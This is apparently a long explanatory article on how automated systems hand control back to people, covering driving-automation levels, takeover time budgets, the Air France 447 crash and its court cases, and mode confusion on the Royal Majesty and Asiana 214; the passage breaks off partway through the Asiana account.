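# Handing control to humans at the limits of automation

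## How automation returns control to people

Most automated machines work only within a limited range of conditions, and many depend on a person to take over outside that range. This transfer of control is called a handover. Some handovers come with an alarm. In 2009, after ice disrupted the airspeed measurements of Air France flight 447, its autopilot disconnected with an audible warning and left the crew to fly by hand. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than five minutes later. Other handovers come without warning. In February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was steering itself and controlling its own speed on a Texas interstate when it hit a Honda stopped in its lane, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), found no record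 of braking or steering by the Ford or its driver before the impact.

In both cases a person was available, but the arrangement failed. People have decades of experience with such arrangements in aviation, shipping and driving. That experience is relevant to a newer problem with AI systems, whose developers may offer safety guarantees that hold only under stated conditions and leave everything else to a human.

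### Envelopes, domains and fallbacks

An operating envelope is the range of conditions for which an automated system is designed, or in which a guarantee about it holds. For road vehicles, the usual term is operational design domain, the conditions for which engineers designed a particular driving feature. The British standards body BSI lists examples in *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), including restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain road characteristics. A feature might work only in motorway traffic jams, or only in a single neighbourhood in good weather.

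A domain in this sense describes what the designers intended, not the road the car is on at a given moment. The US standards agency NIST has proposed a separate "operating envelope specification" to give a structured description of the driving environment that a vehicle could use while driving. The distinction matters for handovers because a machine can detect that it is leaving its domain only if it measures the relevant conditions and compares them with the limits. Speed and location are easy to measure, but an object that the sensors fail to recognise is a much harder case.

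A domain also does not list everything that a feature can deal with. Ford allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph, but above 65 mph the Mach-E's cruise control was designed not to slow for a vehicle that its sensors had never registered as moving. Ford told the NTSB that it chose this limit because the sensors might mistake signs or overpasses for stopped vehicles, and braking suddenly for them would endanger the traffic behind. The owner's manual did not specifically mention the limit. At 74.7 mph, the car was therefore within the speed range of its hands-free mode, but its cruise control would not slow for the Honda.

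The fallback is the person or system that must keep the situation safe when the automation no longer can. According to FAME's *Driving automation fallback* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated mobility, the fallback takes over when the vehicle exceeds the limits of its domain or the automation fails in a way that affects the driving. A person may then resume driving, or the automated system may bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash.

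The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, defines a fallback state in its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) as a predefined state that a ship enters when it cannot stay within its envelope. A ship that is outside its envelope and has not reached a fallback state is in an "unsafe state". One system may leave its own design domain without putting the ship in an unsafe state, provided the ship as a whole remains within its envelope. Every failed handover involves a similar interval, after the system has left its envelope and before the fallback takes effect.

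### Who watches the road

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering society SAE International, sorts driving automation into six levels based on the roles of the person and the automation in the driving task and in the fallback. The driving task covers everything a driver does in real time, including steering, controlling speed and monitoring the surroundings, but not decisions such as where to go.

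| Level | What the feature does | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no driving automation | At most warns or intervenes briefly | The driver | The driver |
| 1: driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | The driver | The driver |
| 2: partial automation | Steers and controls speed | The driver | The driver |
| 3: conditional automation | Does all the driving in its domain | The automation | A user who must take over when asked |
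| 4: high automation | Does all the driving in its domain | The automation | The automation |
| 5: full automation | Does all the driving everywhere | The automation | The automation |

At Level 3, the automation takes responsibility for watching the road, so the user may look away but must still be able to take over. At Level 4, it also takes responsibility for the fallback. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) gives the example of a Level 3 feature that drives in dense motorway traffic and needs a human driver again when the traffic clears. Its Level 4 example, a feature confined to a mapped urban centre, performs its own fallback. Although a Level 4 car does not need a person to stay safe, *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the SAE terms, points out that it may still need someone to drive it to a destination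 outside its domain.

The levels apply to whichever feature is engaged, so the same car can be at Level 2 on one stretch of road and Level 0 on the next, and the driver's duties change with the level. The levels also describe the role that the design assigns to each party, regardless of what the parties actually do. In SAE International's example, a driver who uses adaptive cruise control and neglects to watch the road still has the role of driver. A car operating at Level 2 may therefore have nobody watching the road, even though the driver is supposed to.

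At Level 3 the standard relies on a "fallback-ready user". FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025) records the definition as a qualified person who is able to operate the vehicle and is receptive to its requests to intervene and to evident failures in it. A burst tyre would presumably count as an evident failure. But if the automation misjudges the road, issues no request and gives no other sign of trouble, there is in practice no fallback, because the user is allowed to be reading and the definition gives no reason to expect a response.

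In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, a legal commentary on the ship code, Leite Neves da Luz describes the general problem as a "capability gap", which arises when rules make a person responsible for a ship but the surrounding system does not give them the information, time, authority or means to act. The code calls for crews and remote operators to have "ample time and sufficient information" to take control. Whether a design meets that demand can partly be calculated, but the calculation depends on how the handover begins.

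### Three patterns of failure

In an announced disconnection, the automation detects that it has reached a limit, alerts the person and gives up control. Air France 447 is the standard example. The person knows at once that the machine has stopped flying or driving. The hard part is working out what is wrong, perhaps after hours of inactivity, and responding correctly.

In an undetected exit, the system leaves its envelope, or meets an event it cannot handle, and gives no warning. The Texas crash fits this description, as do several fatal Tesla crashes on roads that Autopilot was not designed for. Psychologists who study driving call this a silent failure. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) traces such failures to a malfunction, a limitation that the system cannot recognise, or an object that it misclassifies or misses.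 A car might lose track of one edge of its lane and begin to follow another road marking. The steering still looks purposeful, and only someone watching the road can tell that it is wrong.

Mode confusion occurs when the control arrangement changes, or differs from what the operators believe, and nobody notices. It can happen even when the machine is working as designed. The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the crash of Asiana flight 214 and the collision of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* all involved operators who misunderstood which functions a system was performing or who had control of them. Drivers can make the same mistake on a smaller scale. When a driver accelerated past 80 mph in the Mach-E's hands-free mode, the car switched automatically to a mode that required hands on the wheel. The instrument panel showed a different icon for each mode, but a driver who wasn't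 looking at the panel wouldn't see the icon change.

A real accident can fit more than one of these categories. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a crash in October 2022 in which a Level 2 car moved itself onto a curved exit ramp without slowing down. The assistance then switched off with no warning or request to take over, and the driver swerved only just before hitting the guardrail. This was an undetected exit, because the car had met a bend it could not manage, but it was also a case of control passing to a driver without notice.

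The patterns are still worth distinguishing because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. An earlier alarm gives a pilot more time after a disconnection, but it is useless in an undetected exit because the condition that would trigger it is never detected. Mode confusion calls for changes to displays and procedures. A better obstacle detector would not have helped the crew of a warship work out which console controlled the steering.

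### The time a takeover needs

Taking over involves several steps. A driver who is reading a phone must notice that something has changed, look at the road, understand the situation, decide what to do, and then brake or steer. After that the vehicle has to become stable again, since a violent turn of the wheel can replace one danger with another. The takeover can succeed only if

*time available > notice + look + understand + decide + act + stabilise*

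where each term on the right is the time that the step takes. The steps overlap somewhat in practice, so the plain sum is a slightly cautious estimate.

Researchers have standard terms for parts of this sum. The time budget is the time between a car's takeover request and when the person must be in control. Takeover time runs from the request to the person's first deliberate control input. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) defines that input as a steering movement of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed beyond 10 per cent of its travel. Takeover time therefore omits most of the final step. Mole and colleagues report from earlier laboratory work that drivers respond to a silent steering failure within about one to two seconds when the need is obvious, but may take considerably longer to steady the car. Takeover time is therefore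 only the minimum that a time budget must cover.

A few seconds of warning can determine whether a driver avoids a crash. At 74 mph, close to the speed of the Ford in Texas, a car covers about 33 metres every second, so it travels 66 metres in 2 seconds, 165 metres in 5 seconds and 330 metres in 10 seconds. If a stopped vehicle blocks the lane and hard braking slows the car by 7 metres per second every second, a reasonable figure for a dry road, the car needs 78 metres to stop. With 2 seconds' warning, the driver cannot stop in time, even with instant reactions.

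The average takeover time across studies in one meta-analysis that Liang and colleagues cite is 2.72 seconds. A driver who takes that long covers 90 metres before braking and needs 168 metres in all to stop. A 5-second warning provides 165 metres, so the driver hits the obstacle, though at only about 13 mph. With a 10-second warning, the driver can spend more than 7 seconds looking and thinking and still stop in time.

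Averages are a poor basis for a time budget. In the same meta-analysis, mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, and the distribution within a study usually has a long tail of slow responders. A budget that suits the average driver is too short for many of them. Liang and colleagues conclude that outcomes improve as the budget rises above the time a driver needs, but get worse again when it becomes unnecessarily long, partly because a driver who sees no hazard may dismiss an early request as a false alarm.

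How much time a person should get to take over also depends on what they were doing. In the simulator study *Highly automated driving*, participants could read a text while the car drove itself and had 8 seconds to regain control. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a simulated car in which people could sleep on a reclined seat. It gave them 30 seconds to take over and then stopped.

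All of these time budgets start with a request to take over, but in an undetected exit the time starts to run out when the automation fails, and there is no fixed limit on how long a person may take to notice. Mole and colleagues therefore measure how much time is left when the driver responds. If a drifting car will cross the edge of its lane in 4.7 seconds and the driver takes 2 seconds to react, 2.7 seconds remain for the correction. A driver who is looking elsewhere may let all 4.7 seconds pass without noticing the drift. Mode confusion can have the same effect even when the crew is attentive, because people who believe the machine is in control have no reason to act.

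### What the evidence can show

Accident reports are the best source on how failures happen. Investigators with access to recorders, wreckage and the manufacturer's engineers can reconstruct a single failure in detail, and one such investigation described the Mach-E's 65 mph limit. The reports cannot show how often such failures happen, because nobody investigates the handovers that go well. Even the number of crashes may be uncertain. The NTSB concluded that the data US regulators collect on crashes involving partial automation are "likely not comprehensive", in part because manufacturers learn of some crashes late.

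Experiments can establish causes. Mole and colleagues varied the severity of a steering failure and the driver's mental load while holding the rest of the scene constant, so they could attribute differences in response to those two factors. However, the setting was artificial. Each trial lasted 15 seconds and contained a steering error, though some errors were negligible. A driver who expects trouble every 15 seconds is in a very different position from a commuter whose car has behaved well for a year. Track tests with real vehicles also have limits. Li and colleagues used two young, experienced drivers whom they had briefed in advance, so the minimum reaction times they propose, 4.12 seconds for braking and 1.87 seconds for steering, may well be too short for other people.

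Records from fleets in ordinary service include uneventful takeovers, which accident reports leave out, but many conditions vary at once in these records. From 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds, less than half the 2.72 seconds found in the research literature. They interpret the gap as a sign that real cars and simulators give different results. They may be right, but the drivers, their tasks and the reasons for the takeovers could also have differed, and the averages alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

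## Air France 447

Air France 447, an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 and crashed less than four hours later. Its flight recorders lay under 3,900 metres of water for almost two years. Once they were recovered, France's air accident investigators, the BEA, could reconstruct the flight almost second by second. The BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) describes a handover in which the pilots had far more time than a driver usually gets. Forty-six seconds passed between the autopilot's alarm and the sustained stall warning, and the airspeed fault that caused the alarm cleared by itself in about a minute.

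### How the A330 measures and uses airspeed

An airliner works out its speed from two pressures. A Pitot probe, a small tube that faces forward, measures the total pressure of the oncoming air. Other sensors measure the static pressure, which is that of the surrounding atmosphere. Below the speed of sound, the two are related by a standard equation:

*total pressure ÷ static pressure = (1 + 0.2 × M²)^3.5*

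Here M is the Mach number, the aircraft's speed as a fraction of the speed of sound. At Mach 0.8 the total pressure is about 52 per cent higher than the static pressure. If ice partly blocks the tube and the measured difference falls to about 6 per cent, the computers calculate Mach 0.3, although the aircraft has not slowed. In the BEA's worked example, this error cuts the displayed speed from 272 to 97 knots. It also lowers the displayed altitude by about 300 ft, because the computers use the Mach number to correct the altitude.

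The A330 has three heated Pitot probes, each supplying a separate speed calculation. The computers compare the three results and reject one that strays from the others. This works well when a single probe fails, but one cloud can block all three. Where ice crystals are very dense, they collect inside the tubes faster than the heaters can clear them, usually for a minute or two.

The autopilot, which flies the aircraft, and the autothrust, which sets the engine power, depend on these speeds. So do the flight directors, which are crossbars on each pilot's main display that show where to point the aircraft. All three systems need at least two valid sources of air data. When fewer than two remain, the autopilot disconnects with an alarm, the crossbars vanish, and the engines stay at their last power setting until a pilot moves the levers.

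The flight controls depend on airspeed too. A pilot's sidestick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces according to a set of rules called a control law. If the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, exceeds a critical value, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Under normal law, the computers prevent this by limiting the angle, even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. When the computers reject the airspeeds, they switch to alternate law, which lacks that protection and relies on a stall warning. In the version that engaged on Air France 447, moving the stick forward or back had much the same effect as before, but moving it sideways acted directly on the control surfaces, so the aircraft rolled in a way its pilots were not used to.

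Ice in the three pitot tubes could therefore disable the autopilot, autothrust and stall protection almost simultaneously, at an altitude with little room for error. In cruise at Mach 0.8, the A330's angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the level that triggers the stall warning.

### From the disconnection to the sea

The captain went to rest at about 2:02 (all times are UTC), leaving two copilots at the controls as the aircraft approached a belt of tropical storms. The pilot flying, in the right-hand seat, was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours. The pilot monitoring, on the left, had 6,547. The pilot flying was uneasy about the weather and had talked several times of climbing above the cloud, but the air was too warm for the aircraft to climb far. At about 2:08 the copilots turned 12 degrees left, probably to avoid storms on the radar.

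The speed readings began to fail at about 2:10:04, and the autopilot disconnected a second later. "I have the controls," said the pilot flying. A gust had tipped the aircraft to the right, and the bank reached 8.4 degrees in two seconds. He moved the stick left to correct it but also pulled it back. The nose rose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft began to climb at up to 7,000 ft per minute. His large sideways inputs also kept the aircraft rocking for half a minute.

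No airliner has the engine power to sustain such a climb at 35,000 ft, so the aircraft was trading speed for height. By conservation of energy, an aircraft flying at 460 knots loses roughly 80 knots in a 3,000 ft climb if thrust only balances drag.

The monitoring pilot said "we've lost the speeds" at 2:10:16 and began reading out failure messages. He then noticed the climb and asked the pilot flying several times to descend. The pilot flying agreed and lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. By 2:10:36 the left-hand speed display was correct again and showed 223 knots, about 50 fewer than before the disconnection.

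At 2:10:51, near 37,500 ft, the stall warning began and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The pilot flying selected full power and pulled the nose up. Recovery required lowering the nose to reduce the angle of attack. The aircraft reached about 38,000 ft and began to fall. At 2:11:37 the monitoring pilot took control, but the pilot flying took it back almost immediately without announcing it.

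The captain returned at 2:11:42. The aircraft was soon falling at about 10,000 ft per minute, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. The monitoring pilot told him that they had "tried everything". None of the three men identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28 with its nose still 16 degrees up, 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

### What the crew could see and hear

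The autopilot disconnection alarm was loud but did not indicate the cause. The speed anomaly was much harder to notice because it began as a brief drop on a display, at night and in cloud, while the pilots were occupied with the weather. The BEA concluded that the crew detected the disconnection first and then had to work out what had caused it.

The cockpit's failure screen was little help. The computers had detected a conflict between the airspeed readings, but the messages listed only its consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change to alternate law. No message named airspeed as the problem or pointed to a procedure. One message gave a maximum speed without a minimum, which may have led the pilots to fear they were flying too fast. The pilot flying's later behaviour gives this some support. During the stall he said "I have the impression we have speed", cut the engines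 to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes.

The flight directors may have reinforced the mistake. The autopilot and autothrust stayed off until someone switched them back on, but the flight directors' crossbars returned by themselves whenever two speed readings agreed. Pilots could easily take this as a sign that the guidance was sound. Before the failure, the crossbars had guided the pilots to hold the cruising altitude. Afterwards they guided them to hold a rate of climb, at first 6,000 ft per minute and later 1,400. As the long stall warning began, they were directing the pilots to raise the nose slightly. A line of text on the display identified the new mode, but neither pilot read it out. The BEA thought the pilot flying probably followed the crossbars but could not prove it. If he did, the accident involved mode confusion as well as an announced disconnection.

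Several things made the stall warning easy to discount. Two short bursts had sounded soon after the disconnection and then stopped, partly because the false speeds had altered the threshold for the warning. An altitude alert had then sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long warning began. The limit speeds were missing from the displays, so no visual signal specific to a stall accompanied the spoken warning. The A330 did not show its pilots the angle of attack either.

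The stall warning also had a serious flaw, because it could stop while the aircraft was still stalled. If all three measured speeds fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silenced the warning. The designers chose this because the sensors need a strong airflow to work and false warnings are dangerous too. But at the extreme angles of this stall, the measured speeds fell below 60 knots while the aircraft was falling, so the warning stopped within seconds of the captain's return. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, which was the correct input, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he then raised the nose, which was the wrong input, and the warning stopped.

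The stall was well established before the warning first stopped, so this flaw did not cause it. The BEA thought it was "doubtless already too late" to recover by the time the captain returned. The flaw matters more as an example of a monitor that failed in the conditions where the crew most needed it.

### How other crews managed the same failure

At first, the handover required only gentle corrections from the crew to keep the wings level. The BEA simulated the period up to 2:10:54 without the pilot's inputs and found that the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, with very little change in pitch or altitude.

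The aircraft could not have flown on like that indefinitely. The autothrust had been reducing power when it disconnected, and it left the engines at 84 per cent of their reference speed, but level flight needed 95 per cent. In alternate law, an A330 with too little thrust will eventually slow to a stall even if nobody touches the stick, so the crew had time to think but still had to increase the power.

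The BEA also studied 13 other cases in which A330s and A340s from five airlines lost reliable airspeed in cruise. The autopilot disconnected in all 13, and the stall warning sounded in nine. One aircraft's speed reading was continuously invalid for 3 minutes and 20 seconds, much longer than the initial fault on Air France 447. Every aircraft nevertheless stayed within its flight envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes and angles in which it can fly safely. Altitude generally varied by no more than about 1,000 ft, apart from deliberate descents of up to 3,500 ft.

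Most of the crews achieved this by holding the aircraft near its cruising attitude or descending to gain a larger margin. The official procedure for unreliable airspeed was to switch off the autopilot, flight directors and autothrust, then set a known combination of pitch and power, which in cruise meant raising the nose to about 5 degrees. The BEA found no sign in the flight data or the crews' accounts that anyone had applied this procedure, even from memory. Four crews did not recognise the problem as unreliable airspeed.

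These cases rule out the strongest version of the claim, that the handover was beyond human ability, but they are much weaker evidence that it was safe. The BEA selected events for which it had crew reports, so the sample could not include a crash that killed the crew. Even if the 13 events had been a random sample, 13 successes would be compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a failure rate as high as one in five, and an airline could not accept even a small fraction of that rate.

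The pilots of an A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM first reacted much like the Air France pilot but recovered. In November 2003, ice blocked at least two of the aircraft's Pitot probes. When the autopilot disconnected, both pilots pulled back, one of them as far as the stick would go, and the nose reached 13 degrees. They too set off the stall warning several times, but they saved the aircraft by pushing the nose down hard in response, and their altitude varied by less than 600 ft.

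The BEA's human-factors group asked whether another crew would have responded in the same way. It thought so for much of the sequence, because any crew would have been surprised, other crews had also failed to use the procedure, and many had dismissed brief stall warnings as false. The BEA could also explain the pilot's first sharp pull on the stick as a startled reaction. It had much more difficulty explaining the pulling that followed. It suggested several reasons, including his earlier wish to climb and his preoccupation with the roll, but could not choose between them.

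The evidence therefore suggests that most crews could survive the handover, but that nobody should have relied on it. Its safety depended on pilots diagnosing the fault and applying a procedure, and real crews were surviving without doing either.

### What the pilots had practised

All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the previous training season, but the exercise differed from the real failure in almost every important respect. It took place below 10,000 ft, and the three speed readings went wrong together, so the computers detected no conflict and displayed no failure messages. The crew had to notice that the speed did not fit the aircraft's pitch and power. Air France pilots told the BEA that the exercise involved little or no surprise and that they expected to use the emergency procedure. Over the Atlantic, the copilots faced a sudden alarm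 and a crowded screen of messages, without the pattern they had learned to recognise.

Their stall training had similar limits. They had practised at around 10,000 ft, mainly to see how the protections of normal law worked. They had also met the stall warning in alternate law, but they were expecting it and had prepared their response. At low altitude, the margin between normal flight and the warning is wider, and full power is more effective. The take-off version of the stall procedure used full power and a pitch of 12.5 degrees, and the BEA thought the pilot flying might have been trying to apply it at 37,000 ft.

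No simulator of the time could have given the crew realistic practice in the fully developed stall that followed. Manufacturers built the simulators' flight models from test data that covered only the known flight envelope, so the simulators had no valid data for such a stall and did not reproduce the violent shaking of the real aircraft. The exercises therefore taught pilots how to recognise and escape from an approaching stall, but not how to recover from one that had already developed.

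The copilots also had not trained in flying by hand at high altitude. The autopilot normally did that work, so at 2:10:05 they had to take over a task they almost never performed. We need experiments to determine whether manual skill fades with disuse, because we cannot separate the effects of lost skill from those of surprise or missing instruction in a single accident.

### Causes and recommendations

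The BEA concluded that the accident began with the blocked probes, followed by the flying pilot's inappropriate inputs and the crew's failure to connect the missing airspeed readings with the right procedure. The monitoring pilot noticed the climb late, and the flying pilot did not correct it enough. The crew did not recognise the approaching stall or diagnose the stall once it happened, so they made none of the inputs that could have ended it.

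To explain these errors, the BEA pointed to the training, the lack of a clear message about the airspeeds, the flight directors and the weaknesses of the stall warning. It also criticised how the industry learned from earlier incidents. Airbus, Air France and the regulators knew that ice crystals could block the probes, and Air France had begun replacing its older ones, modifying the first aircraft on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash. But these organisations treated the risk as under control because a procedure for lost airspeed existed and earlier flights had ended safely. They had not noticed that crews were not using the procedure.

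The safety case assumed that a crew would first steady the aircraft and then diagnose the fault. The BEA observed that the two steps could fail together, because a crew that has lost control of the flight path has little attention left for diagnosis, and without a diagnosis it cannot find the procedure that would help. In terms of the takeover sum in the previous section, the time the pilots needed to understand the fault and stabilise the aircraft grew as their own actions reduced the time available.

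The BEA made 41 recommendations, many of them to the European aviation regulator, EASA. On training, it asked for compulsory practice in manual flying and stall recovery at high altitude, better simulators, and exercises that take crews by surprise. On cockpit design, it asked EASA to consider an angle-of-attack display and a specific message when the computers detect an airspeed conflict. It also wanted a review of the flight directors' automatic return and of the rule that silenced the stall warning at very low speeds. Finally, it recommended making it compulsory to analyse how crews behaved in incidents that ended safely. If the industry had done this before 2009, it could have learned from those incidents that pilots were not taking over from the automation as intended.

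### The dispute over blame

The BEA investigates accidents to prevent others, and its report expressly avoids assigning blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish examined blame in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), which uses Air France 447 as one of its main cases. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human in an automated system can similarly protect the technology and its makers by absorbing the moral and legal responsibility for a failure over which that person had limited control.

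The companies' defence fits the pattern Elish described. Airbus and Air France have always denied criminal liability and blamed pilot error, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). Much of the BEA's evidence supports Elish. The computers had in effect already made a diagnosis but did not show it to the pilots, whose training had prepared them for a different event.

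The phrase "limited control" is a problem for her argument, because the pilot had ample physical control. Until the aircraft stalled, it did what his stick commanded, and with no commands it would have stayed close to level. But he understood very little of what was happening. If responsibility requires only physical control, much of the blame falls on him. If it also requires a fair chance to understand the situation, a large share shifts to the people who designed the cockpit and the training. The second view seems better for a human fallback, because understanding the situation is most of what the human is there to do. It still leaves room for some criticism of the crew, since others with similar equipment kept control.

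French courts have disagreed about whether Airbus and Air France were guilty. In April 2023 a Paris court acquitted both companies. It found that they had committed some errors of "imprudence" but saw "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, as Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports. Prosecutors had asked the court to drop the charges but then appealed against the acquittal.

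On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter, holding them "solely and entirely responsible", and fined each the maximum of €225,000. AFP reported that the presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked the causal chain in which the pilots acted. According to Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*, the appeal court considered that the companies could have prevented the disaster by acting sooner on known risks, including probe icing and inadequate pilot training.

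The earlier icing incidents can support either side of this argument. The prosecution can treat them as warnings, while the defence can use them to show that crews could cope with the failure, which makes it harder to argue that the companies' omissions caused these deaths. The word "solely" goes further than the BEA did, which included the pilots' inputs among the causes, but deciding criminal responsibility is different from identifying the causes of a crash.

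Airbus announced an appeal on the day of the judgment in *AF447 Flight* (2026). The appeal would go to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, which would review the legal questions. Airbus argued that the conviction contradicted the 2023 acquittal, the prosecutors' earlier position and a 2019 decision by investigating judges to dismiss the case. Air France also announced an appeal, noting that judges had twice ruled out its criminal liability, according to Newswav's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*. The conviction may therefore not be final.

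## Mode confusion: Royal Majesty, Asiana 214 and USS John S. McCain

The pilots of Air France 447 knew at once that the autopilot had disconnected, but not why. In mode confusion, the crew does not even realize that the system's mode has changed, as happened on a cruise ship, an airliner and a destroyer.

### Modes and automation surprises

A mode is a setting that determines how a machine responds to an input. For example, pressing a car's accelerator moves the car forwards in drive and backwards in reverse. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Behind Human Error*, defines a mode error as carrying out an intention in a way that suits one mode when the device is in another. It treats these errors as joint failures because they require both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine whose response to the same input depends on the mode.

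An autopilot may change mode by itself when it reaches a chosen altitude, or because a pilot has moved some other control. Nadine Sarter and David Woods of Ohio State University investigated how airline pilots coped with this. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), they combined pilots' experience in service with an experiment on how well pilots understood and followed their flight management system. They argued that designers had added more modes without giving pilots enough help to keep track of them. Their best-known work on the subject is titled "How in the world did we ever get into that mode?"

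With their colleague Charles Billings, they later wrote about "automation surprises", in which an aircraft does something its crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. The crew is already mistaken about what the automation is doing before the surprise, and may not discover the mistake until the aircraft is in trouble.

People may not know which mode is active, or they may know its name but misunderstand what it does. A clearer display can correct the first mistake but does little for the second.

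### Royal Majesty: a day and a half of dead reckoning

The *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston around noon on 9 June 1995, with 1,509 people on board. At 10:25 the next evening it ran aground on a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the error to an antenna cable that had come loose 52 minutes into the voyage.

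An autopilot was steering the ship along a programmed track, using the ship's position from a GPS receiver to correct for wind and current. When the cable came loose and the satellite signals stopped, the receiver switched automatically to dead reckoning, which calculates a ship's position from its last known position and its speed and compass heading. This method does not account for sideways drift from wind and current, so the calculated position stayed on the track while an east-north-easterly wind carried the ship towards Nantucket.

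The ship drifted off course slowly, by 17 miles in 33.5 hours, an average of half a knot, while it was making 14 knots or more.

The receiver signaled the change by chirping for one second and then displaying "SOL", meaning that it had no valid satellite position, and "DR", for dead reckoning. But these characters were much smaller than the normal status information, and the receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officers kept watch. The main console looked the same. The receiver could also be connected to a louder external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

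The officers knew what the abbreviations meant and had seen them many times, because the satellite signal sometimes dropped out for a few minutes. The NTSB thought the officers may have learned to pay little attention to them. All of the officers testified that they did not see the abbreviations during the voyage.

The autopilot did not detect the change because its maker and the receiver's maker made different assumptions. Raytheon's receiver marked its dead-reckoning positions as invalid but still labelled them as GPS data. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a GPS receiver without a signal to send blank fields or a position that stopped changing, so it had not programmed the autopilot to read the invalid marker. The industry's data standard had no agreed way for a GPS receiver to report that it was using dead reckoning.

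The ship had several checks on its position, but most relied on the faulty data. The officers plotted the GPS receiver's coordinates on a paper chart every hour. The master looked at the chart and at an electronic map, and both showed the ship on its track. An alarm was supposed to sound if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed log, the difference stayed close to zero however far the ship drifted.

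Two instruments could have revealed the error. Loran-C, a navigation system that uses radio stations on land, gave the correct position after the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared it with the GPS at 5 pm and 6 pm and found them about a mile apart. That is hard to reconcile with the ship's drift, which had probably passed 10 miles by then, and the NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the two. The depth sounder had an alarm, but someone had left it at 0 metres, the setting for harbour. At its usual setting of 3 metres, it might have alerted the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

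As the ship neared land, the officers had more clues that it was off course. The chief officer was expecting a buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes, and a radar target appeared at about the right time and place, but glare from the setting sun kept him from confirming it by eye. The target was probably a different buoy, 15 miles from the one he expected. The second officer, who took over at 8 pm, never saw the next buoy in the lanes but told the master that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track. His lookouts reported a yellow light at about 8:30, then several high red lights, and later blue and white water ahead. He acknowledged the reports but took no action. If he had switched his radar from a 6-mile to a 12-mile range, he would have seen Nantucket.

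The NTSB wrote that the officers were in effect "sailing the map display". The second officer switched to manual steering only at about 10:20 pm, when the ship swerved unexpectedly. The master ran to the bridge, found the island on radar and ordered a hard right turn, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could respond.

### Asiana 214: an autothrottle that was on but not controlling speed

Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. Three of the 307 people on board died. The weather was clear, but the radio beam that normally guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service. The pilot flying was an experienced captain but had only 33.5 hours of supervised airline flying on the 777. The pilot monitoring was supervising a trainee for the first time. A third pilot was observing.

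The crew let the aircraft get too high. Lacagnina (2014), in *Mismanaged Descent*, a detailed account drawn from the NTSB's report, puts it 450 ft above the correct height with 5.4 nautical miles to go. The autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers to control engine power, was holding the selected speed at this stage. It stopped doing so through a short chain of events:

1. The flying pilot set 3,000 ft in the altitude selector. This was the height to which the aircraft should climb if the crew abandoned the landing, so the setting was normal.
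2. Less than a minute later, he selected "flight level change" mode to descend faster. In this mode, the automation takes the aircraft to the selected altitude. The aircraft was already below 3,000 ft, so the autopilot raised the nose and the autothrottle added power for a climb.
3. The pilot disconnected the autopilot, pulled the thrust levers back to idle and lowered the nose.
4. His movement of the levers put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it leaves the levers wherever the pilot has put them. It was still switched on, but it was no longer controlling the speed.

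The pilot flying believed that the autothrottle was "always working" and would go back to holding the selected speed. He also relied on a safety feature that could "wake up" the autothrottle and add power if the aircraft became too slow, but on the 777 this feature did not work in HOLD. According to Informa Markets, the autothrottle would have added power as the speed fell if it had been fully disconnected, but not while it was connected and in HOLD.

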